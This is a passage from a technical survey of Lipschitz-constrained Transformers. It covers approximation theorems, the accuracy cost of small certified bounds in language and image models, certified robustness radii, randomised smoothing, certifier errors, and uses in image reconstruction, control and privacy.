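To see this, we can divide the interval into 125 equal pieces and place one token at the left or right end of each piece. Coding theory guarantees that we can choose more than 10 million such contexts so that any two differ in at least 32 pieces. The Wasserstein distance between any two is then at least 32/125², slightly more than 0.002. A target in the class can rise or dip by 0.001 at each of these contexts independently, and each combination needs its own network. With an error below 0.0001 and 1,250 pieces, the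 same argument gives more than 10⁷⁰ bits.

This limit applies to every architecture, so it is not a defect of the gradient-step design. But it means universality gives little information about how well a trained network of practical size will perform.

Research on Transformers without a Lipschitz constraint has produced more quantitative results. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets* (2026) reports that standard Transformers can learn smooth functions from data at the best rate that any method can guarantee. In *Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) construct networks that avoid the usual exponential growth in size with the number of inputs. The number of bits still has to grow, so these networks must store more information in each weight.

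Furuya and colleagues did no experiments, so it remains unknown whether training can find good networks of this form. Training would also have to deal with the token regions that limit the step sizes. These regions cause no difficulty in the proof, because each averaging layer only needs a bound on |φ̂|, and a 1-Lipschitz function that is zero somewhere in Ω cannot exceed the diameter of Ω in absolute value on Ω.

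*Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) suggests a way to replace these regions. It proves that ordinary attention is globally Lipschitz in the query if the context is strongly sub-Gaussian, a condition on how quickly the distribution's tails fall off. It also proves a converse when the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. For a Gaussian context, the attention weights shift the distribution without changing its variance. With single-number tokens, variance 1 and A = 1, every step size up to 2 is therefore safe, even though the tokens are unbounded.

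### Replacing the attention layer

Furuya and colleagues suggest looking for other attention layers whose Lipschitz constants are easier to bound. They expect their proof to work for any design that can represent the identity map and is closed under maxima and minima. These two properties are not sufficient, because a network without attention has both but ignores the context. The design must also be able to average functions of the context tokens.

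Plain averaging satisfies all three requirements. Consider the layer

x → x − ηAȳ,

where ȳ is the mean of the context tokens. It shifts all queries equally, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the query for every η. Its context constant is exactly η‖A‖, and no region has to be estimated. With gradient-step feed-forward layers, it gives the same approximation theorem.

This layer cannot select tokens by their content, so few people would choose it over softmax attention. A network without softmax would have to approximate each such selection with many separate averages. The practical comparison is therefore how large a network each design needs for useful targets, which the theorem does not address.

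### Was it the first such theorem?

Furuya and colleagues describe Theorem 8 as, to the best of their knowledge, the first approximation result for Transformer architectures that preserve Lipschitz continuity. Two years earlier, however, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Flow Matching in Latent Space with Transformers* that Transformers can approximate smooth functions while keeping a bounded Lipschitz constant. They needed this result to analyse flow matching, which generates data by moving random points along a learned velocity field.

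Their result concerns functions on the d-dimensional unit cube with m continuous derivatives. Let K be a bound on the sum of the largest absolute values of the function and its partial derivatives up to order m. For an error of ε, there is a Transformer with

- on the order of log(K/ε) blocks,
- on the order of (K/ε)^(d/m) heads per attention layer, and
- a Lipschitz constant of at most a fixed multiple of K, however small ε is.

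With d = 10 and K/ε = 10, the number of heads is on the order of 10¹⁰ for m = 1 and 100 for m = 5. The theorem gives network sizes, which Theorem 8 does not, and it also allows several outputs.

The theorem is weaker in other respects. The Lipschitz constant of the network can be much larger than that of the target. For example, the sum of 100 inputs divided by 10 is a 1-Lipschitz function, but its K is 20 even for m = 1, and K is then multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem also treats the input as a vector of fixed length, which the network cuts into a fixed number of tokens, so it does not provide one network for contexts of every length.

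Jiao and colleagues also replace the softmax average in the attention layer with the value vector of the highest-scoring token, multiplied by that score. The operation behind this layer is discontinuous, although they describe it as continuous. If two tokens' scores change from 1 and 1.001 to 1.001 and 1, the output jumps from 1.001 times the second token's value vector to 1.001 times the first token's.

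A network of such layers can be discontinuous, and therefore not Lipschitz. The networks in the theorem satisfy the bound because the definition of the network class requires it. Jiao and colleagues suggest spectral normalisation, weight clipping and gradient penalties to control the Lipschitz constant in practice, but limiting the weights alone cannot remove the discontinuities.

Furuya and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore too broad if it covers every approximation theorem for Transformers with a controlled Lipschitz constant. However, Theorem 8 appears to be the first for Transformers whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz in the query for every permitted setting of the weights, and it matches the target's constants exactly.

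### Follow-up work on maps between distributions

Much of the related work since February 2026 concerns maps whose output is a distribution instead of a number. A Transformer produces such an output when it updates every token in the context. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* studies which of these maps Transformers can approximate without a Lipschitz constraint.

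Furuya, Nelsen and Cole found an obstacle that does not exist when the output is a single number. A Transformer moves tokens but cannot split them or change their weights. If the context is a single token at 0 and the desired output has half its weight at −1 and half at 1, the Wasserstein-1 error is at least 1 for every network. A Transformer also cannot change the weights of two tokens from one half each to one third and two thirds, which leaves an error of at least 1/3. Bayesian updating requires such changes because it keeps the possible values and adjusts their probabilities.

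The universality theorem assumes that weight does not concentrate near any single value of a suitable function of the tokens. Compact families of distributions with densities satisfy this condition, but no finite context does, because each of its tokens carries a positive share of the weight. The theorem therefore applies to idealised contexts with infinitely many tokens, not to actual sequences.

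*Continuous transformations of probability measures and their transport representations* (2026) restricts the targets instead of the contexts. It considers maps between distributions that are Lipschitz and never split a token's weight. A family of token-updating functions can approximate these maps, including on finite contexts, if it can approximate every function that is continuous in both inputs and L-Lipschitz in the query. When output tokens are single numbers, Theorem 8 provides such a family after rescaling, since C can be arbitrarily large. Longer token vectors would require a version of the theorem with several outputs.

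## What the constraint costs in trained models

Theorem 8 guarantees that a suitable Lipschitz Transformer exists, but not that training can find one. In experiments so far, Transformers with small certified Lipschitz bounds have predicted Shakespeare well but general internet text badly. Newhouse and colleagues trained both the Shakespeare and internet-text models, using weighted residual averages, attention scores divided by d, and limits on every weight matrix.

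### A good small model and a poor larger one

The Shakespeare model has 2 million parameters and three blocks and predicts one character at a time. With a certified Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. Its loss on held-out text, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct character, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline by Andrej Karpathy. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 28 and 23 percent for the correct character. Another constrained model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of 6.02.

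This does not show that the constraint improves predictions. The baseline was deeper and wider and was trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. But it used the AdamW optimiser instead of Muon, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may be poorly tuned. They also chose their own best models from a sweep of 800 training runs.

Newhouse and colleagues had to allow matrix norms of up to about 2 to reach this performance. If every matrix had reached that limit, the certified bound would have been several thousand, so most norms must have stayed well below the limit. Training worked this well only when each layer learned half as fast as the next, and they could not explain why.

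The larger model has 145 million parameters and 12 blocks. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on internet text as quickly as possible. The table lists the results.

| Model and limit on matrix norms | Certified bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline, no limit | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
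| Modula baseline, no limit | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 1,464 |
| Spectral normalisation, 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap, 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap, 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation, 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.6 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the speedrun baseline. The constrained model's last step multiplies all scores by 8, so the earlier layers contribute a factor of only about 1.25 to the bound.

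Raising the limit on the norms to 8 recovers most of the accuracy but makes the bound too large to be useful. Matching the baseline took a limit of 16 and four times as much training text, still less than a third of what Karpathy's original version needed. Newhouse and colleagues report no model of this size with a bound between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy rises in that range.

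Part of the drop in accuracy comes from changes to the architecture rather than from the limits on the weights. To make the network Lipschitz and easier to analyse, Newhouse and colleagues removed several features that help the speedrun model learn quickly, including extra skip connections and learned scale factors. The unconstrained baseline, named after Modula, a software library from Large and colleagues, reached 37.4 percent. The best model with a limit of 8 came within a percentage point of that baseline on the same amount of text.

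### More stable training

The constrained models trained without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the weight limits from the same design, training diverged. The constrained models' internal values also stayed small, which may allow them to run at lower numerical precision. The largest value was 148,480 in the baseline and 160 in the constrained model of equal accuracy. The maximum for the standard 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504.

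Kim and colleagues had found a similar benefit in 2021. They trained character-level models on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and compared dot-product attention, L2 attention with equal query and key matrices, and a contractive version that divides L2 attention by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The table shows the best test loss at each depth with a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot-product | L2 | Contractive L2 |
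|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

With two layers, the contractive model was far behind. With 16 layers, it came within 0.012 of the best dot-product model, so depth made up for most of what each layer lost. A more careful learning-rate schedule let Kim and colleagues train deeper dot-product models, with some loss of performance. These experiments constrained only the attention layers, so they do not show how much performance would be lost by imposing a small bound on the whole network.

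The constraint does not seem to have reduced accuracy in LipsFormer, an image model by Qi and colleagues. They compared it with CSwin, an established image Transformer, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. LipsFormer's three sizes reached 83.5, 83.8 and 84.6 percent accuracy, while the corresponding CSwin models reached 82.7, 83.6 and 84.2 percent. LipsFormer also did not need warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually.

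In shorter runs, Qi and colleagues changed one component at a time. The standard version reached 81.6 percent, and replacing cosine attention with L2 attention gave 81.3 percent. The loss exploded with dot-product attention, and training did not converge with layer normalisation. So neither component works in the LipsFormer recipe, although ordinary Transformers train well with both when they use warmup.

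The gain over CSwin may not come from Lipschitz continuity. Removing LipsFormer's convolution layers lowered its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in the short runs, slightly more than the smallest model's 0.8-point lead over CSwin. More importantly, Qi and colleagues enforced their bound only at the start of training, and Newhouse and colleagues found that the released code sets ε to zero, which may rule out a finite bound even then. The ImageNet results therefore show that Lipschitz-inspired components can work well, but not that a network with a small certified bound can reach this accuracy.

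Newhouse and colleagues also trained a version of LipsFormer with a positive ε on their internet text. It reached 30.1 percent accuracy with a bound of about 10¹³⁰, worse than their own models with a limit of 8. But the test was not ideal for LipsFormer, because it is an image model, the training run was short, and half of its residual branches were randomly skipped during training.

### Dividing the outputs by L

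Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as well as unconstrained ones, contrary to common belief. They start from the fact that dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions, accuracy or actual resistance to attack.

They proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can represent a decision boundary of any shape. For two classes, one such function is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. The constraint only limits how quickly the score changes away from the boundary. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it learned 99.96 percent of the labels. They accept that the constraint does limit regression, where the values themselves have to be right.

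Training, however, does not directly maximise accuracy. It usually minimises cross-entropy, which rewards confidence as well as correct answers. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a score f(x), this loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where the temperature τ sets how strongly a given score counts. (In many other papers, temperature means the inverse of this number.) An unconstrained network can make up for a small τ by increasing its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

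For example, suppose that 90 percent of the data lie at the point 0 with label −1, and 10 percent lie at the point 1 with label 1. A 1-Lipschitz function can separate the two points, but its scores there can differ by at most 1. With τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the scores are about −2.34 and −1.34. Both are negative, so the classifier gets every example of the rarer class wrong. With τ = 10, the best scores are about −0.61 and 0.39, and the classifier labels every example correctly. The rarer class is classified correctly once τ exceeds log 17, or about 2.83.

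Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature, τ = 1, is partly responsible for the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. When they tuned the temperature, or the margin in a different loss, a small convolutional network without residual connections or batch normalisation reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

Tuning does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the example, a score of −2.34 certifies that no input change smaller than 2.34 can alter the answer for the common class. With τ = 10, the certified distances are 0.61 and 0.39. They cannot add up to more than 1, because the two points are 1 apart. Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where changing the temperature or margin moved networks along a curve from high accuracy to high robustness. At very low temperatures, the best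 function maximises the average certified distance, counting mistakes as negative. For some data, its error rate can be close to one half even though a perfect classifier exists.

Béthune and colleagues explain why ordinary training produces large Lipschitz constants that accuracy does not require. An unconstrained classifier that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its cross-entropy by enlarging its scores. They proved that if the loss approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without bound. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99 percent.

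Rescaling does little for a language model, which has to output probabilities as well as a top-ranked token. Dividing the 145-million-parameter model's scores by 10²⁶⁴ would make it 1-Lipschitz and, in exact arithmetic, leave its top-ranked token the same. But the model would then give about 50,000 tokens almost exactly the same probability, and its loss would rise from 3.28 to about 10.8. Multiplying the scores by 10²⁶⁴ before the softmax would restore the probabilities, but also the original bound. Newhouse and colleagues did not rescale their outputs this way, though they suggest that adjusting the temperature during training might help.

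### Does the constraint exclude good predictors?

The model with a bound of 10 is 18 percentage points less accurate than the speedrun baseline. This may be because no network with so small a Lipschitz constant can predict text well.

A Lipschitz bound of 10 probably does not by itself prevent confident next-token prediction, because texts are made of discrete tokens. In the norm that Newhouse and colleagues use, two perpendicular token vectors of size 1 are about 1.4 apart, and so are two texts that differ in one such token. A 10-Lipschitz function can therefore give the correct next token of each text a score of 7 and every other token a score of −7, with all scores shrinking linearly to 0 at a distance of 0.7 from the text. With 50,000 possible tokens, this function gives the correct one a probability of 96 percent.

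The function is a giant lookup table, so nobody could learn it from data. Similar words also tend to have vectors closer together than 1.4, so the scores can change less between them. But the example shows that a Lipschitz constant of 10 does not force accuracy down to 21 percent.

The architecture with matrix norms of 1 is much more limited than the class of all 10-Lipschitz functions. Its attention is almost uniform, and each block can change the token vector only slightly. The rescaled GELU also has a slope of only about 0.89 for large positive inputs, so the feed-forward layers lose some of the slope that the bound allows.

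A larger network might overcome these limits. Kim and colleagues' results suggest this, since their contractive model caught up when they added layers. Furuya and colleagues' theorem also allows unlimited width and depth, but it applies to a different architecture and gives no useful estimate of the size required. Newhouse and colleagues report only one model of this size with a limit of 1, so their results do not show how much a wider or deeper one would gain.

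The Shakespeare model predicts well with a small bound, but on an easier task. There are only a few dozen possible characters, and the last few letters contain much of the information needed to predict the next one. The model also has only six residual connections, so each block can change the token vector four times as much as in the larger model.

### Is the certified bound too loose?

Another explanation is that accurate networks have moderate Lipschitz constants, but the calculated bounds are too loose to show it. If the model with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ had a true constant of 50, a network could be 50-Lipschitz while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the 18-point loss would come from the poor certification method.

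There is strong evidence that the bounds are loose. For the model with a limit of 16, the first step of the calculation allows token vectors to reach a size of about 10²⁵, but the largest value seen on real text was 160. If we assume that no token vector exceeds 160, the second step still gives a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶. Most of the bound comes from assuming that every layer stretches differences as much as its weights allow, always in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

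In Scaman and Virmaux's smaller, ten-layer network, this assumption made the bound about a thousand times too high. Castin and colleagues found that attention's sensitivity grew more slowly with input length on real text than on adversarial inputs. However, the Lipschitz constant has to cover adversarial inputs too, so low sensitivity on ordinary text does not prove that the constant is small. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounds for later work, and there appears to be no good estimate of the true constant for any of their language models.

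A loose bound weakens the contractive attention of Kim and colleagues, because they divide each layer's output by the bound. If the bound is three times too high, the layer has a third of the effect it could safely have. Their search for steep inputs found none that reached the bound, but they could not tell whether the bound was too high or the search had missed steeper inputs.

A lower certified bound can still accompany greater robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 image classifiers, both about 45 percent accurate. One was trained with Muon and a soft cap and had a bound of 15.2, while the other was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. When they attacked both networks with increasingly large changes to 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly and took larger changes to fool. It was less confident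 on unaltered images, but its confidence declined more gradually.

The factor of 501 between the two bounds does not measure relative robustness, because dividing the second network's outputs by 501 would make the bounds equal without changing how easily an attack succeeds. The networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Both are weak classifiers, at 45 percent accuracy, so the results give little evidence of how much accuracy a good classifier would lose by being made robust.

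### Does training miss better solutions?

The accuracy could also be low because training fails to find good weights that the constraint allows. Newhouse and colleagues found clear evidence of this when they trained about 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 Shakespeare models with different optimisers, learning rates and limits. With weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at a lower Lipschitz bound. The architecture was the same, so training with AdamW had failed to find better networks that the constraint allowed.

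The same happened with LipsFormer on internet text. Its accuracy was 22.7 percent with AdamW, the optimiser from the original paper, and 30.1 percent with Muon. This 7.4-point difference is large compared with the 18-point loss of the model with a bound of 10.

The method used to limit the weights also matters. Among the large models with a limit of 8, the soft cap gave slightly higher accuracy than spectral normalisation, with a bound smaller by a factor of 10²⁴. On CIFAR-10, the soft cap, the hard cap and spectral normalisation came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of a baseline that used Muon with ordinary weight decay, while the other methods came within 4 points.

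*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* suggests another possible improvement, choosing the limit to suit the layer. Many current language models use SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer that multiplies two functions of the token coordinate by coordinate. When the token changes, the change in one factor is multiplied by the size of the other. The spectral norm of a factor's weight matrix limits how much the factor can change as a whole, and the length of the matrix's longest row limits how large any one coordinate of the factor can be. Pethick therefore limits both for the matrices that compute the two factors, which hold 44 percent of the non-embedding parameters in a standard language model.

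In Pethick's experiments with SwiGLU blocks, the combined limit was both more expressive and more robust than a limit on the spectral norm alone. Sparrow, an optimiser based on these limits, trained a small language model faster than Muon with no extra overhead per step. It helped in models that apply the same block repeatedly and in ordinary ones. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint in the optimiser helped language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language. Both results suggest that constraints can help training, but neither shows that a large model can be accurate with a small certified bound.

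The model with a bound of 10 may have needed more training. It trained smoothly, so instability probably did not hold it back. The model that matched the baseline used four times as much text, and Newhouse and colleagues report no run of that length with a limit of 1. They also had no principled way to choose the matrix norms, the attention scale or the final scale, so they tried many values. These runs took only 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 processors, so it would take little compute to train the same model for longer, and with more layers, to see whether time or size is the obstacle.

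A loose bound is the best supported of the three explanations, because the calculated and observed sizes differ so much. But a tighter bound would only change what one can certify about the accurate models. It would not improve the model with norms of 1, whose low accuracy must come from its restricted architecture, its training or both.

Gradient-step attention could have different trade-offs, because its Lipschitz bound in the query does not grow with depth but its steps become very small when attention is sharp. Nobody appears to have published results for a language model built from such layers.

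## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees in safety-sensitive use

A classifier's prediction changes only when another class's score exceeds that of the predicted class. A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the scores can change with the input, which gives a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change.

### The certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and let L be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. At the input x, class c has the highest score. If the scores change by a vector v, the lead of c over another class j changes by v_c − v_j. This is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2‖v‖. An input change δ changes the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer stays the same as long as

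‖δ‖ < gap / (√2 L),

where the gap is the difference between the two highest scores. The right-hand side is the certified radius. Computing it takes one run of the network, because the gap can be read off the scores. Luo and colleagues prove the same result for every p-norm, with 2^(1 − 1/p) in place of √2. The factor is 2 for the maximum norm.

For a gap of 0.5, the radius depends on L as follows.

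| Lipschitz bound L | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.035 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵ |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 0.35 allows one colour value to change by about 90 steps, and a radius of 0.035 allows about 9. The bound for the 145-million-parameter language model gives a radius far smaller than ordinary rounding errors.

The formula assumes Euclidean distances for both inputs and scores, but Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) size. In a language model with 50,000 scores, a score change of RMS size 1 has a Euclidean length of about 224, and all of it could fall on the top two scores. With a bound of 10 in their norm, a gap of 0.5 between those two scores guarantees the same top prediction only for input changes of RMS size up to 0.00016, while the token vectors have RMS size up to 1.

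Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. If a classifier's two scores are x and 0, its constant is 1 and the answer changes at distance x, but the formula gives a certified radius of only x/√2. Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly would remove this loss.

Without a Lipschitz bound, a large gap is not evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

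Training has to aim for large gaps between the correct class's score and the others, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny gaps can certify only tiny radii. One common method subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. The correct class then ranks highest only if its original score exceeds every other score by enough to certify the radius ε.

### Certified accuracy on images

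Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The smallest radius usually reported is 36/255, or about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of this length, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.65 of a brightness step. Changing every value by two steps, a common small attack, gives a length of 0.43, slightly beyond the largest radius in the table below, 108/255 (about 0.42).

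The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) and the others from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). "Generated" means the training data included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | How it combines positions | Training images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
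| CertViT | L2 attention | original | 75.1 | 33.1 | – | – |
| LipShiFT | shifts | with generated | 73.6 | 65.2 | – | – |
| CPL | convolution | original | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | convolution | original | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | convolution | original | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | shifts | original | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | convolution | with generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
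| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | shifts | with generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

CertViT is the only network in the table that uses attention, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is about half that of the others. That accuracy is even lower on harder datasets, at 9.1 percent on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is similar to theirs, so its weakness is mainly in the certificates.

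LipShiFT has the layout of an image Transformer but replaces attention with fixed shifts between neighbouring positions. It reaches 65.2 percent on CIFAR-10, 35.8 percent on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet. A residual convolutional network with the same number of parameters, 49 million, and also trained with generated images, reaches 78.1 percent on CIFAR-10.

There is also some doubt about LipShiFT's certificates. Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1 − p at test time, where p is the share of values that dropout removes at random during training. This is valid only if the deployed network scales its values down by the same factor. The most common form of dropout does not do this at test time, so if LipShiFT uses that form, its certificates are too large.

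CPL is Meunier and colleagues' network of gradient-step layers, with convolutions as the matrices and the step size set to its limit. Gradient-step layers can therefore give useful certificates in a trained network, though the newer designs do better. Brau and colleagues report that a 2024 comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers by Prach and colleagues found that the residual connection in gradient-step layers improves performance.

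On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion parameters and reaches 57.0 percent accuracy, with 41.2 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0 percent accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy, compared with 14.2 percent certified accuracy for the best earlier Lipschitz network. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of radius 1 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by less than one brightness step.

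Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises with network size. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. On the smaller datasets, very large models needed generated images to keep improving. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy, so making up the difference with data alone would require much larger training sets.

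In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had certified a Transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz Transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. The best certified image models now borrow ideas from Transformers but leave out attention.

### Certificates without a built-in bound

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, including an ordinary Transformer. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the top class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the next class p₂, the certified radius is

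(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this, too, is a Lipschitz certificate, since the function Ψ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the original network does.

The vote shares are estimates, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues put this chance below 0.1 percent in typical work, which requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. They consider even this error rate unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. In many applications, though, ordinary mistakes matter more. Their own model for radius 1 misclassifies 59 percent of ImageNet images even without an attack.

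Randomized smoothing is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic calculation. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with certification nearly ten times as fast, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices.

Verification methods leave the network unchanged and calculate which outputs a given set of inputs can produce. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical methods propagate approximate bounds through the layers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* introduced the first such algorithm for Transformers. This was difficult mainly because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and makes each position depend on the others.

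In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) report that general verification tools scale badly to large Transformers, even on CIFAR-sized images. They instead fix an input X and bound how far the output can move when X changes by at most ε. A local Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of points in the neighbourhood, which is more than a certificate needs. For example, x² can change by at most 3 when x starts at 1 and moves by at most 1, but its local Lipschitz constant over that range is 4.

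As in the proof for attention divided by d, their bound has one part for fixed attention weights and one for the change in the weights. They calculate the maximum of the first part exactly, as ε times the spectral norm of a matrix. The second part grows with the size of the input, which helps explain why layer normalisation is useful. The bound on one layer's output then becomes ε for the next layer.

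The bound from Havens and colleagues gave useful certificates for image Transformers with ordinary attention on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used the older Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax. The correct value of 1/2 would halve the second part of their bound.

### Errors in the certifier

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier and proved it correct with Dafny, a language for verified programs. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

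Power iteration is another source of error because it can underestimate the spectral norm, which makes the radius too large. Gram iteration works with the whole matrix and approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

Low-precision arithmetic can also invalidate a bound. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the matrix exponentials that keep its weights orthogonal. It restores orthogonality once per pass through the data. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 in theory, but a strict certificate for the deployed network would have to account for rounding errors.

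### Convergence, control and privacy

In some systems the Lipschitz bound guarantees that an algorithm works, whether or not anyone attacks it. In image reconstruction, for example, a program must recover a sharp image from a blurred or incomplete measurement. Plug-and-play methods alternate between a step that makes the image fit the measurement better and a step that removes noise with a neural network. If the network can increase the distance between two images, the repeated steps may never converge.

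A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not quite enough for convergence. The map that sends x to −x is 1-Lipschitz, but repeating it only alternates between two points. A gradient-step layer with a step size strictly below 2/L, where L is the smoothness constant of its potential, avoids this. If its step size is θ · 2/L, the layer computes

(1 − θ)x + θT(x),

where T is the layer with the largest permitted step and is 1-Lipschitz. Part of the input always remains, which damps the oscillation. For the potential x²/2 and a step of 1.8, for instance, the map is −0.8x, and repeating it converges to zero.

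A map is called averaged if it is a weighted average of the identity and a 1-Lipschitz map. A composition of averaged maps is also averaged, and applying an averaged map repeatedly converges to a fixed point if it has one. Sherry and colleagues used gradient-step networks in this way to remove blur from images. Convergence does not show that the resulting image is correct, since a network that always returns a blank image also converges immediately.

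Another method trains a 1-Lipschitz network to tell real images from poor reconstructions and uses its score as a penalty. Brau and colleagues explain that, under an assumption about the data, the ideal score is the distance from an image to the set of real images. They also describe simulations of analogue audio circuits in which neural networks replace the nonlinear parts. The simulation must solve an equation iteratively at each time step, and the iteration converges if the combined map shrinks distances.

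In control, the same reasoning applies to a feedback loop. Suppose a machine's state x becomes 0.5x + u(x) at each step, where u is a neural controller. If u has a Lipschitz constant of 0.4, the loop shrinks any difference between two states by at least 10 percent per step, so at most about 12 percent of a disturbance remains after 20 steps. With a constant of 0.6, the bound allows a disturbance to grow by 10 percent per step, or almost sevenfold over 20 steps, so it no longer guarantees stability, though the loop may still be stable.

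Predictive control uses a model of the machine to plan ahead. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* applies a Lipschitz constraint to that model, which limits how much an error in the measured state can grow over the planned steps.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. The standard training method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, and adds noise in proportion to that limit. Handling each gradient separately takes extra memory and time. Brau and colleagues describe later work by Béthune and colleagues that derives the limit from the architecture instead, so no gradient has to be shortened.

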